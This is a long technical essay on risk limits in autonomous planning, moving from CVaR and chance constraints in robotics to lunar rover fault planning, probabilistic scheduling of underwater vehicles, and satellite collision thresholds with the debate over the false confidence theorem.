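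Another common measure in robotics, the average cost plus a multiple of the variance, violates the first axiom. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has four equally likely costs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its costs vary more, so it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44. The robot chooses the second because its score is lower.

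Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. Under the first, if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both is the sum of the separate deposits. Under the second, two robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit. CVaR meets all six axioms, as do the average cost and the worst case. Every other measure that meets them is a weighted average of CVaR at different values of α. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

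Coherent measures also offer some protection against errors in the model, because each one equals the highest average cost under any probability distribution in a certain set. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the model does. At α = 5%, the model's 1% chance of entering the zone by 10 meters can therefore rise to 20%, which again gives an average of 2 meters.

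The case for CVaR is weaker when a violation either happens or doesn't. Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints suit such events, including collisions. If Z is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the probability r of a collision is no more than α, CVaR is r/α, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision.

When violations differ in size, someone has to put them on a common scale. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, which again requires pricing violations, something many users of a limit want to avoid. They also doubt whether the axiom about two robots makes sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on target as separate tasks, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean.

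CVaR also requires more knowledge of rare events, since the planner has to know how bad they are as well as how often they happen. Even their probability can be hard to establish. *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, calls a confidence level of 99.9% meaningless unless the user is sure about the tails of the distribution.

CVaR does not solve Blau's dilemma either. If a violation counts as 1 and α = 50%, the risky plan in the forecast example has a CVaR of 0.2. If the limit is 0.2 and applies after every report, a perfect forecast again lowers the reward from 10 to 9.1. Majumdar and Pavone show that CVaR can also make a planner initially reject a plan that it would accept in every situation that could follow. They recommend applying the measure one step at a time, from the last step backward, but concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

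### A stricter stand-in for a chance constraint

Users who care only about the probability of a violation may still want CVaR because it makes the planner's problem easier. Nemirovski and Shapiro use it as a safe approximation, meaning a stricter condition that guarantees the original one. Let F be the amount by which a plan exceeds a boundary, with negative values for a plan that stays inside. For any positive number t,

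$$\Pr(F > 0) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(1 + F/t,\ 0)\bigr],$$

because the expression inside the brackets is at least 1 whenever F is positive and never falls below zero. If the right-hand side is at most α for some t, the plan meets the chance constraint. Searching for the best t turns this into the condition that CVaR of F at level α is zero or less.

If F is a convex function of the plan and the available plans form a convex set, the plans that satisfy the CVaR condition also form a convex set, which a chance constraint does not guarantee. Other convex functions could replace the one in the brackets, but Nemirovski and Shapiro prove that none gives a tighter bound. The drawback is that the CVaR condition is more conservative than the stated limit requires. For a normally distributed error and a limit of 1%, it raises the safety margin from 2.33 to 2.67 standard deviations, which lowers the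 actual risk to about 0.4%.

The approximation also makes the planner sensitive to the size of a violation, even though the user limited only its probability. Suppose the limit is 5% and the vehicle usually stays 1 meter outside the forbidden zone. If it enters by 10 meters in 1% of cases, the average of F over the worst 5% of cases is (1% × 10 − 4% × 1)/5%, or 1.2 meters, and the planner rejects the plan. If it enters by only 1 centimeter in those cases, the average is about −0.8 meters, and the plan passes. But a plan with the 10-meter violation would also pass if the vehicle usually stayed 3 meters outside the zone, because clearance in ordinary cases offsets a deep violation in a rare one.

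*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) applies the same condition to a simulated robot arm that puts a box into a narrow slot. The slot leaves 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, and the robot's initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. When the controller used the worst 5% of cases, it succeeded in 82% of 11 trials and never hit the outside of the slot. When it used the worst 50%, it succeeded in 55% and hit the outside in 27%.

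A controller labeled chance-constrained succeeded 50% of the time, but this comparison is weak evidence about chance constraints because that controller never calculated a probability of violation. It planned for the average estimate of the slot's position and ignored the uncertainty around it. The CVaR controller approximated the uncertainty with only 16 samples, so its "worst 5%" was the single worst sample.

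### Ranked rules with a risk measure for each

An operator may want to limit the probability of some violations and the severity of others. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, proposes a way to combine such limits. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each with a way of measuring how badly a trajectory violates it. Wongpiromsarn gives every rule a risk measure ρ, such as the average, VaR, CVaR or the worst case, and a threshold γ. A trajectory's score on the rule is

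$$\max(\rho - \gamma,\ 0),$$

so every trajectory within the threshold scores zero. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. Two rules may also have equal rank or be impossible to compare.

A chance constraint is the special case of a rulebook that ranks a safety rule above performance. Unlike a simple limit, a rulebook can also rank plans that exceed the threshold. If the top rule limits the probability of a collision to 1% and no plan meets it, a plan with a 3% risk ranks above one with a 5% risk. With a threshold of zero, the same rule gives safety lexicographic priority.

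In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s toward pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 meters ahead. If the car slows down, some pedestrians may think it is letting them cross. The top rule measures a collision by the square of the car's speed. Lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort.

| Maneuver | Probability of a collision | Speed squared | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
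| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | Slows traffic a little |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | – | Blocks traffic, uncomfortable |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0% | – | Departs from its lane position |

The car keeps going when the probability of a collision is limited to 0.1%. Under a stricter limit, it brakes, or moves sideways if the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of 1 meter.

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely but less severe. It can be the best option if the top rule considers only the worst case and has a threshold of at least 175 but less than 225. CVaR can give the same result, but only if it averages over the worst 0.13% of cases or fewer. Either way, the threshold has to be high enough that hitting a pedestrian at 13 m/s (about 48 km/h) counts as acceptable. The worst-case rule ignores probability, so slowing down gently would satisfy it even if a collision were certain.

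## A solar rover in lunar shadow: faults, delays and schedules

The severity of a violation matters less when every violation ends the mission. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023), in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions*, plan for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. The rover can't recover once its battery has run down, even if it had almost reached sunlight, so they consider only the probability of failure.

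The rover is looking for water ice, much of which probably lies in permanently shadowed regions, low ground that the Sun never reaches. It has to enter them on battery power and return to sunlight in time to recharge. Because the Sun stays close to the horizon, hills cast long shadows that move quickly, and a sunlit place may be dark a few hours later.

The main danger is delay, because a fault can stop the rover until its software or the operators on Earth deal with it. This does no harm in sunlight, but a rover stopped in shadow may miss its last chance to recharge.

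### Why no route is certain to be safe

In a second paper, Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, the planner has to visit as many scientific sites as possible under a limit on the probability of losing the rover. Faults occur independently at a known average rate α per kilometer driven. The number of faults over a distance d then follows a Poisson distribution, so

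$$\Pr(\text{at least one fault}) = 1 - e^{-\alpha d}.$$

At one fault per 5 km, α is 0.2, and a fault interrupts a 1 km drive with probability 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. On a 5 km drive, the probability of at least one fault is 63%, and the probability of three or more is 8%.

In the main simulation, each fault stops the rover for 10 hours, during which it uses 800 of its battery's 7,000 watt-hours (Wh). Nine faults in the dark would therefore drain a full battery. The probability of nine or more faults on a 1 km drive is about one in 850 billion, but a larger battery could never reduce it to zero. A constraint that must never be violated would therefore forbid every drive into shadow. The operators could instead require the rover to survive any three faults, for example, but that would not guarantee that it survives a fourth.

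### Safe havens and the way back

A safe haven is a place with enough sunlight for the rover to stay for a while with little or no supervision. A rover that reaches one with a low battery at the start of a dark period may still run out of power, so Lamarre and colleagues count the rover as safe only if it can hibernate at the haven and still have a required charge at a set time. The planner works backward from that time to find the minimum charge the rover needs at each possible hour of arrival.

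It then calculates the lowest possible probability of failing to reach safety from every combination of place, time and battery charge. This probability, V(x), is 0 if the rover is already safe and 1 if it has run out of time or energy. For any other state x,

$$V(x) = \min_a \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\, V(x'),$$

where a is a drive to a neighboring map cell or a wait, and x′ is the state that follows. Control theorists call this a stochastic reach-avoid problem. Its solution is a recovery policy, which gives the safest action in every state and ignores the scientific sites.

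The planner can store V only for a grid of times and charges, and rounding to the grid can make the risk look lower than it is. With grid points every 150 Wh, rounding a charge of 1,460 Wh to the nearest point overstates it by 40 Wh. Rounding the charge down is always safe, because additional energy never raises the risk. Rounding the time can be unsafe in either direction, because the risk rises and falls as the shadows move. The planner therefore checks the grid times on either side and uses the worse result.

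Lamarre and colleagues compared this cautious rounding with two standard methods, rounding to the nearest point and interpolating between points. They simulated a million random fault sequences from each of 100 starting states. Both standard methods sometimes understated the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the cautious method never did. The cautious method can still miss a short peak in the risk if the grid times are too far apart, and its overestimates build up over long drives.

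### The next site or retreat

The recovery policy tells the rover how to retreat. To decide how far it can go before retreating, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the recovery policy in advance.
2. Search for a quick route through all the sites in a given order, assuming no faults. At every point on the route, calculate the risk as if the rover would abandon its remaining sites and follow the recovery policy after its first fault. Discard any point where the risk exceeds the limit.
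3. If no route remains, drop the last site from the list and search again.
4. Follow the route. After a fault, search for a new route from the rover's present state.
5. If there is none, follow the recovery policy to safety.

Suppose the limit is 2% and the next move is 240 meters, the width of one map cell. The probability of a fault on the way is 4.7%. If the rover arrives without a fault, the remaining risk is 0.5%. If a fault stops it, the risk is 20% even if it retreats as soon as it can. The risk of the move is 0.953 × 0.5% + 0.047 × 20%, or 1.4%, which is within the limit. If the risk after a fault were 40%, the total would be 2.4%, and the planner would discard the move.

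The search runs backward from the last site. The risk at each point depends only on what comes later, so the planner can compute it as soon as the search reaches that point. RAO\*, which searches forward, has to keep revising its estimates. The planner also saves time by considering only the first fault on the route, because the recovery policy accounts for all later ones. However, the planner may miss the best policy, because it doesn't plan for science after a fault until a fault has happened.

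When every route exceeds the limit, the planner chooses the one with the lowest risk. This specifies what a vehicle should do once bad luck has made the limit unattainable, which the limit alone does not.

The search after a fault starts with a fresh 2% limit. As on the racetrack, the risk of the whole mission can therefore exceed 2% even if every plan meets the limit.

### Simulated drives in Cabeus Crater

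Lamarre and colleagues tested the planner on terrain and sunlight maps of Cabeus Crater, near the Moon's south pole. The rover had 82 hours to visit five sites, two of them in shadow the whole time, and end at a safe haven with at least 2,000 Wh of stored energy. It drove at 0.05 meters per second, or 180 meters per hour.

They first planned a route with TEMPEST, an older planner that researchers have used for robots in the Arctic and the Atacama Desert. TEMPEST ignores random faults. Its route took 53.4 hours, and the risk of losing the rover was around 10% along much of it, peaking at 23% near the first site, where the rover was far from sunlight with little charge. With a 2% limit, the new planner found a route that was half a kilometer longer, took 55.9 hours and had a peak risk of 1.7%. Even a rough penalty for losing the rover would probably have justified the extra two and a half hours.

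They then simulated 10,000 missions and compared the planner with the chance-constrained dynamic programming that Ono, Pavone and colleagues developed for Mars landings. Each site visited earned a reward of 1, and every other action reduced the total by 0.001.

| Planner | Average reward | Rovers lost (limit 2%) | Time to first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 2.79 | 0.8% | 2 hours |
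| Route search with recovery policy | 2.77 | 1.5% | 0.5 hours |

Lamarre and colleagues describe dynamic programming as the more conservative of the two, but in this test it earned slightly more and lost about half as many rovers. The new planner's only advantage was saving an hour and a half of computing time, which matters little if the operators can plan before the drive begins. The saving would matter more on a larger map. Dynamic programming must track the sites visited as well as place, time and charge, which made its problem six times as large here, and it must solve that problem repeatedly.

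They ran a larger test on an area of about 8 by 13 km around the place where NASA deliberately crashed a rocket stage in 2009 to look for water. The limit on the probability of failure was 5%, and the rover had to store enough energy to survive the following lunar night. In two runs, the rover had six faults and visited both sites, but it reached safety in only one of them and could no longer do so in the other. Lamarre and colleagues report only individual runs for this test, so there is no failure rate to compare with the 5% limit.

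The limits cover only losses caused by delay. In the model, every fault ends after exactly 10 hours and the rover drives on undamaged, so the 2% doesn't include the risk of a broken wheel or a dead radio. Lamarre and colleagues list faults of different kinds and severities as a subject for future work.

### Dividing risk among uncertain durations

The rover's problem combines a route with a timetable. Other researchers have applied risk limits to timetables alone. A temporal network is a set of events, such as departures and arrivals, with limits on the time between them. In *Chance-Constrained Probabilistic Simple Temporal Problems*, Fang, Yu and Williams (2014) added uncertain durations with known probability distributions to these networks. The user sets Δ, the highest acceptable probability of breaking any time limit.

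Their method gives each uncertain duration i a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, chosen so that

$$\sum_i \bigl[F_i(l_i) + 1 - F_i(u_i)\bigr] \le \Delta,$$

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that the duration is at most t. The schedule must then work for every combination of durations within these ranges. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any duration falls outside its range is at most Δ, even if the durations depend on one another. This is risk allocation again, but each share now pays for ignoring one end of a distribution instead of for one step of a path.

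*Chance-constrained Static Schedules for Temporally Probabilistic Plans* (Fang, Wang and Williams, 2022) gives an example in which dividing the risk unequally makes a mission possible. A vehicle needs at least 240 minutes to reach a site on the seabed and 390 minutes to collect samples there before an eruption. The only uncertain duration is the time from the start of the day to the eruption, which has a mean of 900 minutes and a standard deviation of 150. The scientists accept a 5% risk of running out of time. If they divide that risk equally between an early and a late eruption, the schedule has to allow for any time from about 600 to 1,200 minutes, which is impossible because the work takes 630. Since a late eruption does no harm, they can use a range from 630 to 1,400 minutes instead. This leaves out only 3.6% of cases, so the mission can go ahead.

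The 2014 paper gives an example with two uncertain durations, in which an underwater vehicle has to collect water samples after an eruption. The eruption comes on average 60 minutes after 8 a.m., with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The trip takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The vehicle must arrive within the two hours after the eruption. It should leave as early as possible while keeping the risk of arriving outside that window to at most 1%.

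The main danger is arriving before the eruption, so the vehicle must leave no earlier than the latest eruption time in the first range minus the shortest trip time in the second. If the planner allots a risk of 0.25% to each end of each range, the ranges run from 46.0 to 74.0 minutes for the eruption and from 14.4 to 25.6 minutes for the trip. The vehicle can then leave as early as 74.0 − 14.4 = 59.6 minutes after 8. An early eruption and a slow trip are harmless here because the vehicle would still arrive well within the two hours, so the planner can move nearly all of the risk allotted to them to a late eruption and a short trip.

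| Late eruption | Short trip | Harmless ends | Earliest departure after 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 59.6 min |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 58.0 min |
| 0.74% | 0.26% | almost 0 | 57.8 min |

The last row shows the best division of the risk. The eruption gets the larger share because its time is more uncertain, so a given share of risk narrows its range by more minutes.

The schedule is still very cautious. If the two durations are independent, the vehicle could leave after 52.5 minutes and meet the 1% limit exactly. At 57.8 minutes, the risk is only about 0.05%. The method makes the vehicle wait long enough to be safe even if a late eruption and a fast trip happen together, although that combination is much rarer than either alone. In the dive near the seafloor, by contrast, risk allocation used 3.7 percentage points of the permitted 5%.

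The departure time is also fixed in advance. If the operators could detect the eruption from the base, the vehicle could wait for it and then leave, at 60 minutes on average. It would never arrive too soon, but it would lose about two minutes compared with the best division. Fang and colleagues defend fixed schedules by pointing out that large crews on research ships work to a daily timetable and that transit agencies have to publish one.

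### Faster ways to find a schedule

In a car-sharing application, where a late return delays the next user, the 2014 method improved schedule value by at least 5% over earlier methods. It took about as long to run as the earlier probabilistic method, which minimized the risk of failure without regard to how early the cars came back.

The method solves for the risk shares and the schedule in a single calculation. In *Chance-Constrained Scheduling via Conflict-Directed Risk Allocation*, Wang and Williams (2015) separated the two and found schedules nearly ten times faster in simulated car-sharing problems. One part of their program divides the risk, and another checks whether a schedule exists for the resulting ranges. If none exists, the second part returns the conflict. In the seabed example, the conflict would be that 240 + 390 is more than 600, and the next division of the risk would have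 to start the eruption's range at 630 or later.

This program stopped at the first schedule that met the limit. The 2022 paper tested it on simulated missions with up to 12 underwater vehicles and limits from 5% to 40%, and the program's schedules usually took far longer than the best ones. A combined version first finds any acceptable schedule, then searches for the shortest one using the conflicts it has learned. It solved more problems than the single calculation and ran at close to the speed of the 2015 program.

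Separating the two parts doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues construct a case with 100 parallel activities in which the program could need 4,951 rounds because it finds the conflicts one pair at a time. The single calculation handles the same case with 201 constraints.

### How NASA plans for VIPER

NASA's Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover (VIPER) is a solar-powered rover built to look for ice in permanently shadowed regions. It has not flown. NASA canceled the project, then revived it in September 2025 with a contract for Blue Origin. In October 2026, NASA reported that the rover was fully built and in final testing for a 2027 mission, while teams simulated mission scenarios.

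That date depends on Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 lander, which had not flown either. In May 2026 a New Glenn rocket exploded during a ground test and destroyed the company's Florida launch site, which put the lander's first flight on hold, according to KSL's *The most complicated launch campaign ever* (2026). Under the 2025 contract, NASA would review that flight before deciding whether to send VIPER. The rover has to land by late 2027 to fit in its planned 100 days of science.

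VIPER's main strategic planning program, as Balaban, Booth and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SHERPA*, tests plans by simulation and does not use a chance constraint. SHERPA looks for a plan with a high scientific return using Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method that Vulcan also uses. It then finds the points where the mission is most at risk and prepares alternative branches for them. Finally, it simulates the plan many times with random changes in speed, activity times and power use, and with events such as lost communications. People use the resulting measures of robustness and scientific return to improve the plan or choose between plans.

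The planners also work within fixed limits. The rover's battery lasts about ten hours in shadow. Operators can't contact the rover for about two weeks each month, when the Earth is below the horizon, so it has to park where no dark period lasts longer than 50 hours. Planned routes avoid slopes steeper than 15 degrees.

A plan can satisfy such limits with certainty because they apply only to the intended route and timetable. On the Moon, a fault could still keep the rover in shadow for longer than ten hours. SHERPA's simulations can reveal that danger, but Balaban and colleagues mention no maximum probability of losing the rover. The thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity were closer to a chance constraint, although they served only to trigger a decision.

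The VIPER team used SHERPA to choose a landing site from 88 candidates. The team also used it to study whether the rover could manage with two solar panels instead of three, and kept all three.

Another way to deal with the danger is to change the power source. In November 2026, NASA announced that it was going ahead with PROMISE, a nuclear-powered rover that can work in permanently shadowed regions and through the lunar night. A delay in the dark would not cut off such a rover's power, so its planner would not need to limit the probability of missing the sunlight.

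### Trials at sea

Planners with stated risk limits have left the simulator on underwater gliders, vehicles that move slowly by changing their buoyancy. A team from Caltech, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, MIT and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution developed a program that plans activities and paths under chance constraints. KISS's *2017 Technical Development Progress Update* (2017) reports three trials of it at sea. (KISS is the Keck Institute for Space Studies at Caltech.)

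In March and April 2015, the program helped a glider navigate Scott Reef in the Timor Sea. The team believed no glider had entered the reef before. In Marine Technology News' *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy*, Williams recalled that the team added the program's abilities in layers and tried several approaches to navigation before finding one that managed risk and energy well.

In September 2016, a glider surveyed gas and oil seeps in the Santa Barbara Basin off California. It reached 13 of its 18 goals on time and to within 15 meters, in currents up to 80% of its own speed. Two months later, the program assigned three gliders to several target areas in Cape Cod Bay. The same project's work on Mars rovers, including recovery from camera and drill failures, was done only in simulation.

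In these trials, human operators used the program's advice to plan each dive between surfacings. The trials show that it can produce plans that real vehicles can follow. They provide little evidence about whether its probabilities are right, because KISS reports neither the predicted risks nor how often the gliders broke a safety condition. We can't judge the probabilities from the five missed goals without knowing the probability of success that the planner had calculated for them. Even if no glider came to harm, three trials are too few to test a risk limit. With a 30% risk of losing a vehicle in each trial, all three would still end without a loss about a third of the time.

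## Satellites on close approach: official limits and the effect of poor data

Satellite operators have far more practice with risk limits than the glider teams, because they apply one whenever two objects are about to pass close to each other in orbit. They use tracking data to estimate the miss distance (the distance between the objects at closest approach) and its likely error. From these they calculate the probability of collision, and they commonly plan a maneuver if it exceeds 1 in 10,000.

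The same figure is the limit for the risk to people from falling spacecraft and for the risk of contaminating the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. The reasons for the figure differ, and only some of the limits are binding.

### Where 1 in 10,000 comes from

In its handbook on avoiding collisions in orbit, NASA (2026) recommends that a satellite maneuver when the probability of collision on a close approach exceeds 1 in 10,000. The maneuver should lower that probability to about 3 in a million without raising the probability for any other approach above the limit. NASA says the right limit depends on how much risk an operator tolerates and how many approaches it can handle, and that 1 in 10,000 has proved a sustainable balance between safety and disruption. A cautious operator can choose 1 in 100,000. An operator with too many approaches to handle can allow 1 in 1,000 where a collision would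 produce little debris.

This is only advice for operators outside NASA. NASA has a separate directive with mandatory requirements for its own spacecraft. As NASA noted in 2022, there is no single international standard.

The limit applies to each approach separately, so the total risk over many approaches can be much higher than the limit. Morris, Hejduk and Newman (2025), in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, combined the calculated collision probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024 and got a total of about 1.2%. Hubble can't maneuver, but if it could, following NASA's advice would have lowered the total by only about a third, because most of the calculated risk came from approaches that were each within the limit.

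NASA's *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris* (2021) requires the agency's own projects to keep the risk of a casualty from a spacecraft's uncontrolled re-entry to no more than 1 in 10,000. Each piece that reaches the ground with enough energy to injure someone has a danger area of (0.6 + √A)² square meters, where A is its average cross-section and the 0.6 allows for the size of a person. The risk is the total danger area multiplied by the average population density below the orbit. Six pieces, each with a cross-section of 0.25 square meters, have a total danger area of 7.3 square meters. At 14 people per square kilometer, the risk is 1.02 in 10,000, just over the limit.

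A project that exceeds the limit can steer the spacecraft into an empty part of the ocean instead. The danger is then that the engine burn for re-entry fails, so the requirement becomes

$$\Pr(\text{burn fails}) \times (\text{casualty risk if uncontrolled}) < \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

If the burn fails 10% of the time, the uncontrolled risk must be below 1 in 1,000, and if it fails 20% of the time, below 1 in 2,000. The standard allows a failure probability of up to 10% from faults in the spacecraft's own systems and another 1% from damage by small debris and meteoroids. A project that reached both limits would have a total failure probability of about 10.9%, and its uncontrolled risk would have to stay below 9.2 in 10,000.

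NASA adopted this limit in 1995. The US government later included it in its standard practices, and the European Space Agency also adopted it. The standard justifies the figure mainly by this agreement and because it matches the limit on public risk at US rocket ranges. Agencies can waive the government-wide practices. The US Air Force did so for 37 of the 66 launches conducted for it between 2011 and 2018, because replacing the rockets that exceeded the limit would have cost too much.

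Licensing rules for private companies have the force of law. Until March 2026, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptable reusable launch vehicle risk*, allowed at most 0.0001 expected casualties per re-entry across the whole public, and at most a 1 in a million probability of any individual becoming a casualty. The individual limit prevented an operator from concentrating the permitted risk on a few people, which a planner could do if the only limit applied to a crew as a whole.

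NASA's rules require the Europa Clipper spacecraft to keep the probability of contaminating a body of liquid water below 1 in 10,000, and a single living microbe from Earth counts as contamination, according to the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024). A National Academies task group recommended this figure in 2000 because it had precedents in resolutions of COSPAR, an international committee on space research. The National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) traced the figure to a COSPAR resolution of 1964.

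No experiment can check such a probability. In a sample calculation, the National Academies used cautious values for the inputs but treated them as independent and left out their uncertainty. *Protecting ocean worlds* (2022) reports that experts met in 2018 to examine the inputs for Europa Clipper, such as the radiation and the turnover of Europa's surface.

NASA's debris standard also requires the probability that a spacecraft explodes in orbit to be below 1 in 1,000, and NASA gives a more specific justification for this limit. It started from the goal of keeping the risk to another satellite at about 1 in 100,000. In NASA's reference case, a fragment from an explosion has about a 1% chance of hitting a given satellite during that satellite's working life, so the limit meets the goal. The risk varies with the size and orbit of the spacecraft, but NASA applies the same limit to all of them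 to avoid negotiating one for each mission.

### How poor tracking lowers the probability

Suppose the estimated miss distance d is 100 meters, and the objects collide if their centers pass within R = 10 meters of each other. The error follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in both directions across the path. If σ is much larger than R, the probability of collision is approximately

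$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

As σ grows, the exponential rises toward 1, because a larger error makes a direct hit more consistent with the estimate. But the fraction in front of it falls, because the probability spreads over a larger area and less of it falls within the 10-meter circle.

| Error σ | Calculated probability | Maneuver at a limit of 0.01%? | Chance of detecting a direct hit |
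|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | under 0.0001% | No | 99.9% |
| 100 m | 0.30% | Yes | 98% |
| 500 m | 0.020% | Yes | 50% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | No | 0% |

The probability peaks at 0.37% when the error is 71 meters and drops below the limit again at about 700 meters, an effect called probability dilution. The operator can skip the maneuver at an error of 20 meters because the data show that the objects will miss, but also at 1,000 meters because the data show almost nothing.

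The last column assumes that the objects are in fact heading for a direct hit. The estimated miss distance then varies only because of tracking error, and the exponential in the formula is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The calculated probability exceeds a limit T if the exponential is above 2Tσ²/R², so the chance of detecting the collision is

$$\max\left(1 - \frac{2T\sigma^2}{R^2},\ 0\right).$$

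Sweetser and colleagues published this formula in 2020, and Morris and colleagues applied it to tracking data from three missions. One day before closest approach, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have caught an average of 71% of direct hits for the satellite Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope.

### The false confidence theorem

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017; journal version 2019), Balch, Martin and Ferson argue that dilution is a symptom of a general problem. If the tracking error is ten times the two objects' combined radius, an operator will always calculate at least a 99.5% probability of safety, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. They write that errors this large are typical.

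Their theorem concerns any method that turns data into a probability density for a fixed but unknown quantity θ, such as the true position of one satellite relative to the other. The density must have a finite peak. For any true value of θ and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

$$\Pr(\text{the method gives } A \text{ a probability of at least } 1-\alpha) \ge p.$$

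There is always a false statement to which the method will almost certainly assign a probability close to 1. The proof takes a small region around the true value of θ. The region's probability is at most its size times the peak of the density, so it is below α if the region is small enough. The statement that θ lies outside the region is false, but the method gives it the remaining probability, which is at least 1 − α.

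For two satellites on a collision course, the small region is the circle in which they collide. Balch and colleagues attribute the effect of poor data to the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. An operator with poor data has little reason to believe the satellites will collide, but under this rule, any belief not assigned to a collision counts as belief in a miss.

They also distinguish ignorance of a satellite's path from real randomness in its motion. If a satellite on a collision course fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely, but recalculating the orbit from worse data does not reduce the danger.

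A commenter on the LessWrong post *The False Confidence Theorem and Bayesian reasoning* defends the usual calculation, arguing that someone who knows nothing about two satellites should give a collision a low probability because collisions are rare. The commenter compares the theorem to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Before the shot, it would have been reasonable to be almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle.

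This reply and the detection rates are compatible. Among 20,000 approaches with a calculated probability of 0.005%, about one should end in a collision. That probability can be accurate even though the limit would not prevent the collision, since all 20,000 approaches fall below it and are allowed to go ahead. An operator can use the calculated probability to estimate how often such approaches end in a collision, but needs the detection rate to estimate how many collisions the limit will prevent.

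The standard formula treats every miss distance and direction as equally likely before the tracking data arrive, with no limit on how far apart the objects might pass. The calculated probability is an accurate frequency only if real approaches follow this pattern, an assumption that Morris and colleagues call questionable. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, proposed estimating the pattern from past approaches instead. They had trouble fitting their model, as did Morris and colleagues when they tried it on Hubble's data.

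### Remedies and their cost

One remedy, which Alfano proposed in 2005, is to recalculate the probability with smaller and smaller errors and use the highest result. In the example this is 0.37%, so the operator would maneuver even with an error of 1,000 meters.

Another approach is to assume a direct hit and ask whether the data contradict it. Elkantassi and Davison developed a test of this kind in 2022. In the simplified version that Morris and colleagues describe, the operator calculates the probability that a direct hit would produce an estimated miss at least as large as the one observed. When the errors are equal in both directions, this probability is the exponential from the earlier formula, which is 0.995 for an error of 1,000 meters. If the operator maneuvers whenever the probability is at least 1%, the test misses only 1% of direct hits, however poor the tracking. However, the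 operator can then leave the satellite alone only if the estimated miss is more than three times the error, or about 3 kilometers in this case.

Balch and colleagues get a similar guarantee by drawing an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. The operator maneuvers if the ellipsoids overlap.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the usual calculation but keep a distribution over possible miss distances, constructed so that its intervals contain the true distance as often as stated. In their example, two satellites collide if they pass within 2 units of each other. The true distance is 1.99, the estimate is 5 and the error is 2.5. The usual calculation gives a collision a probability of about 5%, while their method gives it a confidence of 22%.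 The false confidence theorem also covers such distributions, but Cunen and colleagues claim protection only for statements that the distance lies in an interval. This includes a collision, which means a distance between 0 and 2.

In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) measured how much work some of these remedies would create. The table shows events per satellite per year, one day before closest approach.

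| Lowest altitude of orbit | Above the usual limit | Added by Alfano's method | Three-standard-deviation ellipse reaches the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.1 | 1.1 | 78 |
| 350–500 km | 7.8 | 3.5 | 247 |

Most operators could manage Alfano's method, but few could maneuver 78 times a year. Morris and colleagues report a preliminary NASA estimate that the direct-hit test with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would require about eight times as many maneuvers as now. They add that a threshold of 10% or more would still detect at least as many collisions as the present limit does. Much of the increase therefore comes from demanding a far higher detection rate than operators have today.

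### The case for the usual calculation

Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, agree that a low probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare the situation to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large parking lot. The cars are probably not side by side, but better information could show that they are.

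Hejduk and colleagues nevertheless recommend no maneuver in such cases. A maneuver interrupts the mission and can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks, so the operator should have evidence of danger before making one. They also note that about 95% of the objects large enough to destroy a satellite are too small to track. Operators already accept the risk from those objects, and Hejduk and colleagues see no reason to treat a badly tracked object differently.

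On this view, the limit, like the landing thresholds for the 2004 Mars rovers, is used to decide when to act, not to certify that a satellite is safe. The argument from untracked debris is weaker. Operators accept the risk from that debris because they can't avoid it, and that doesn't justify accepting a risk they could avoid. The argument does show that better detection of tracked objects would remove only part of the danger to a satellite. But tracked objects are larger, and collisions with them can leave much more debris for other operators.

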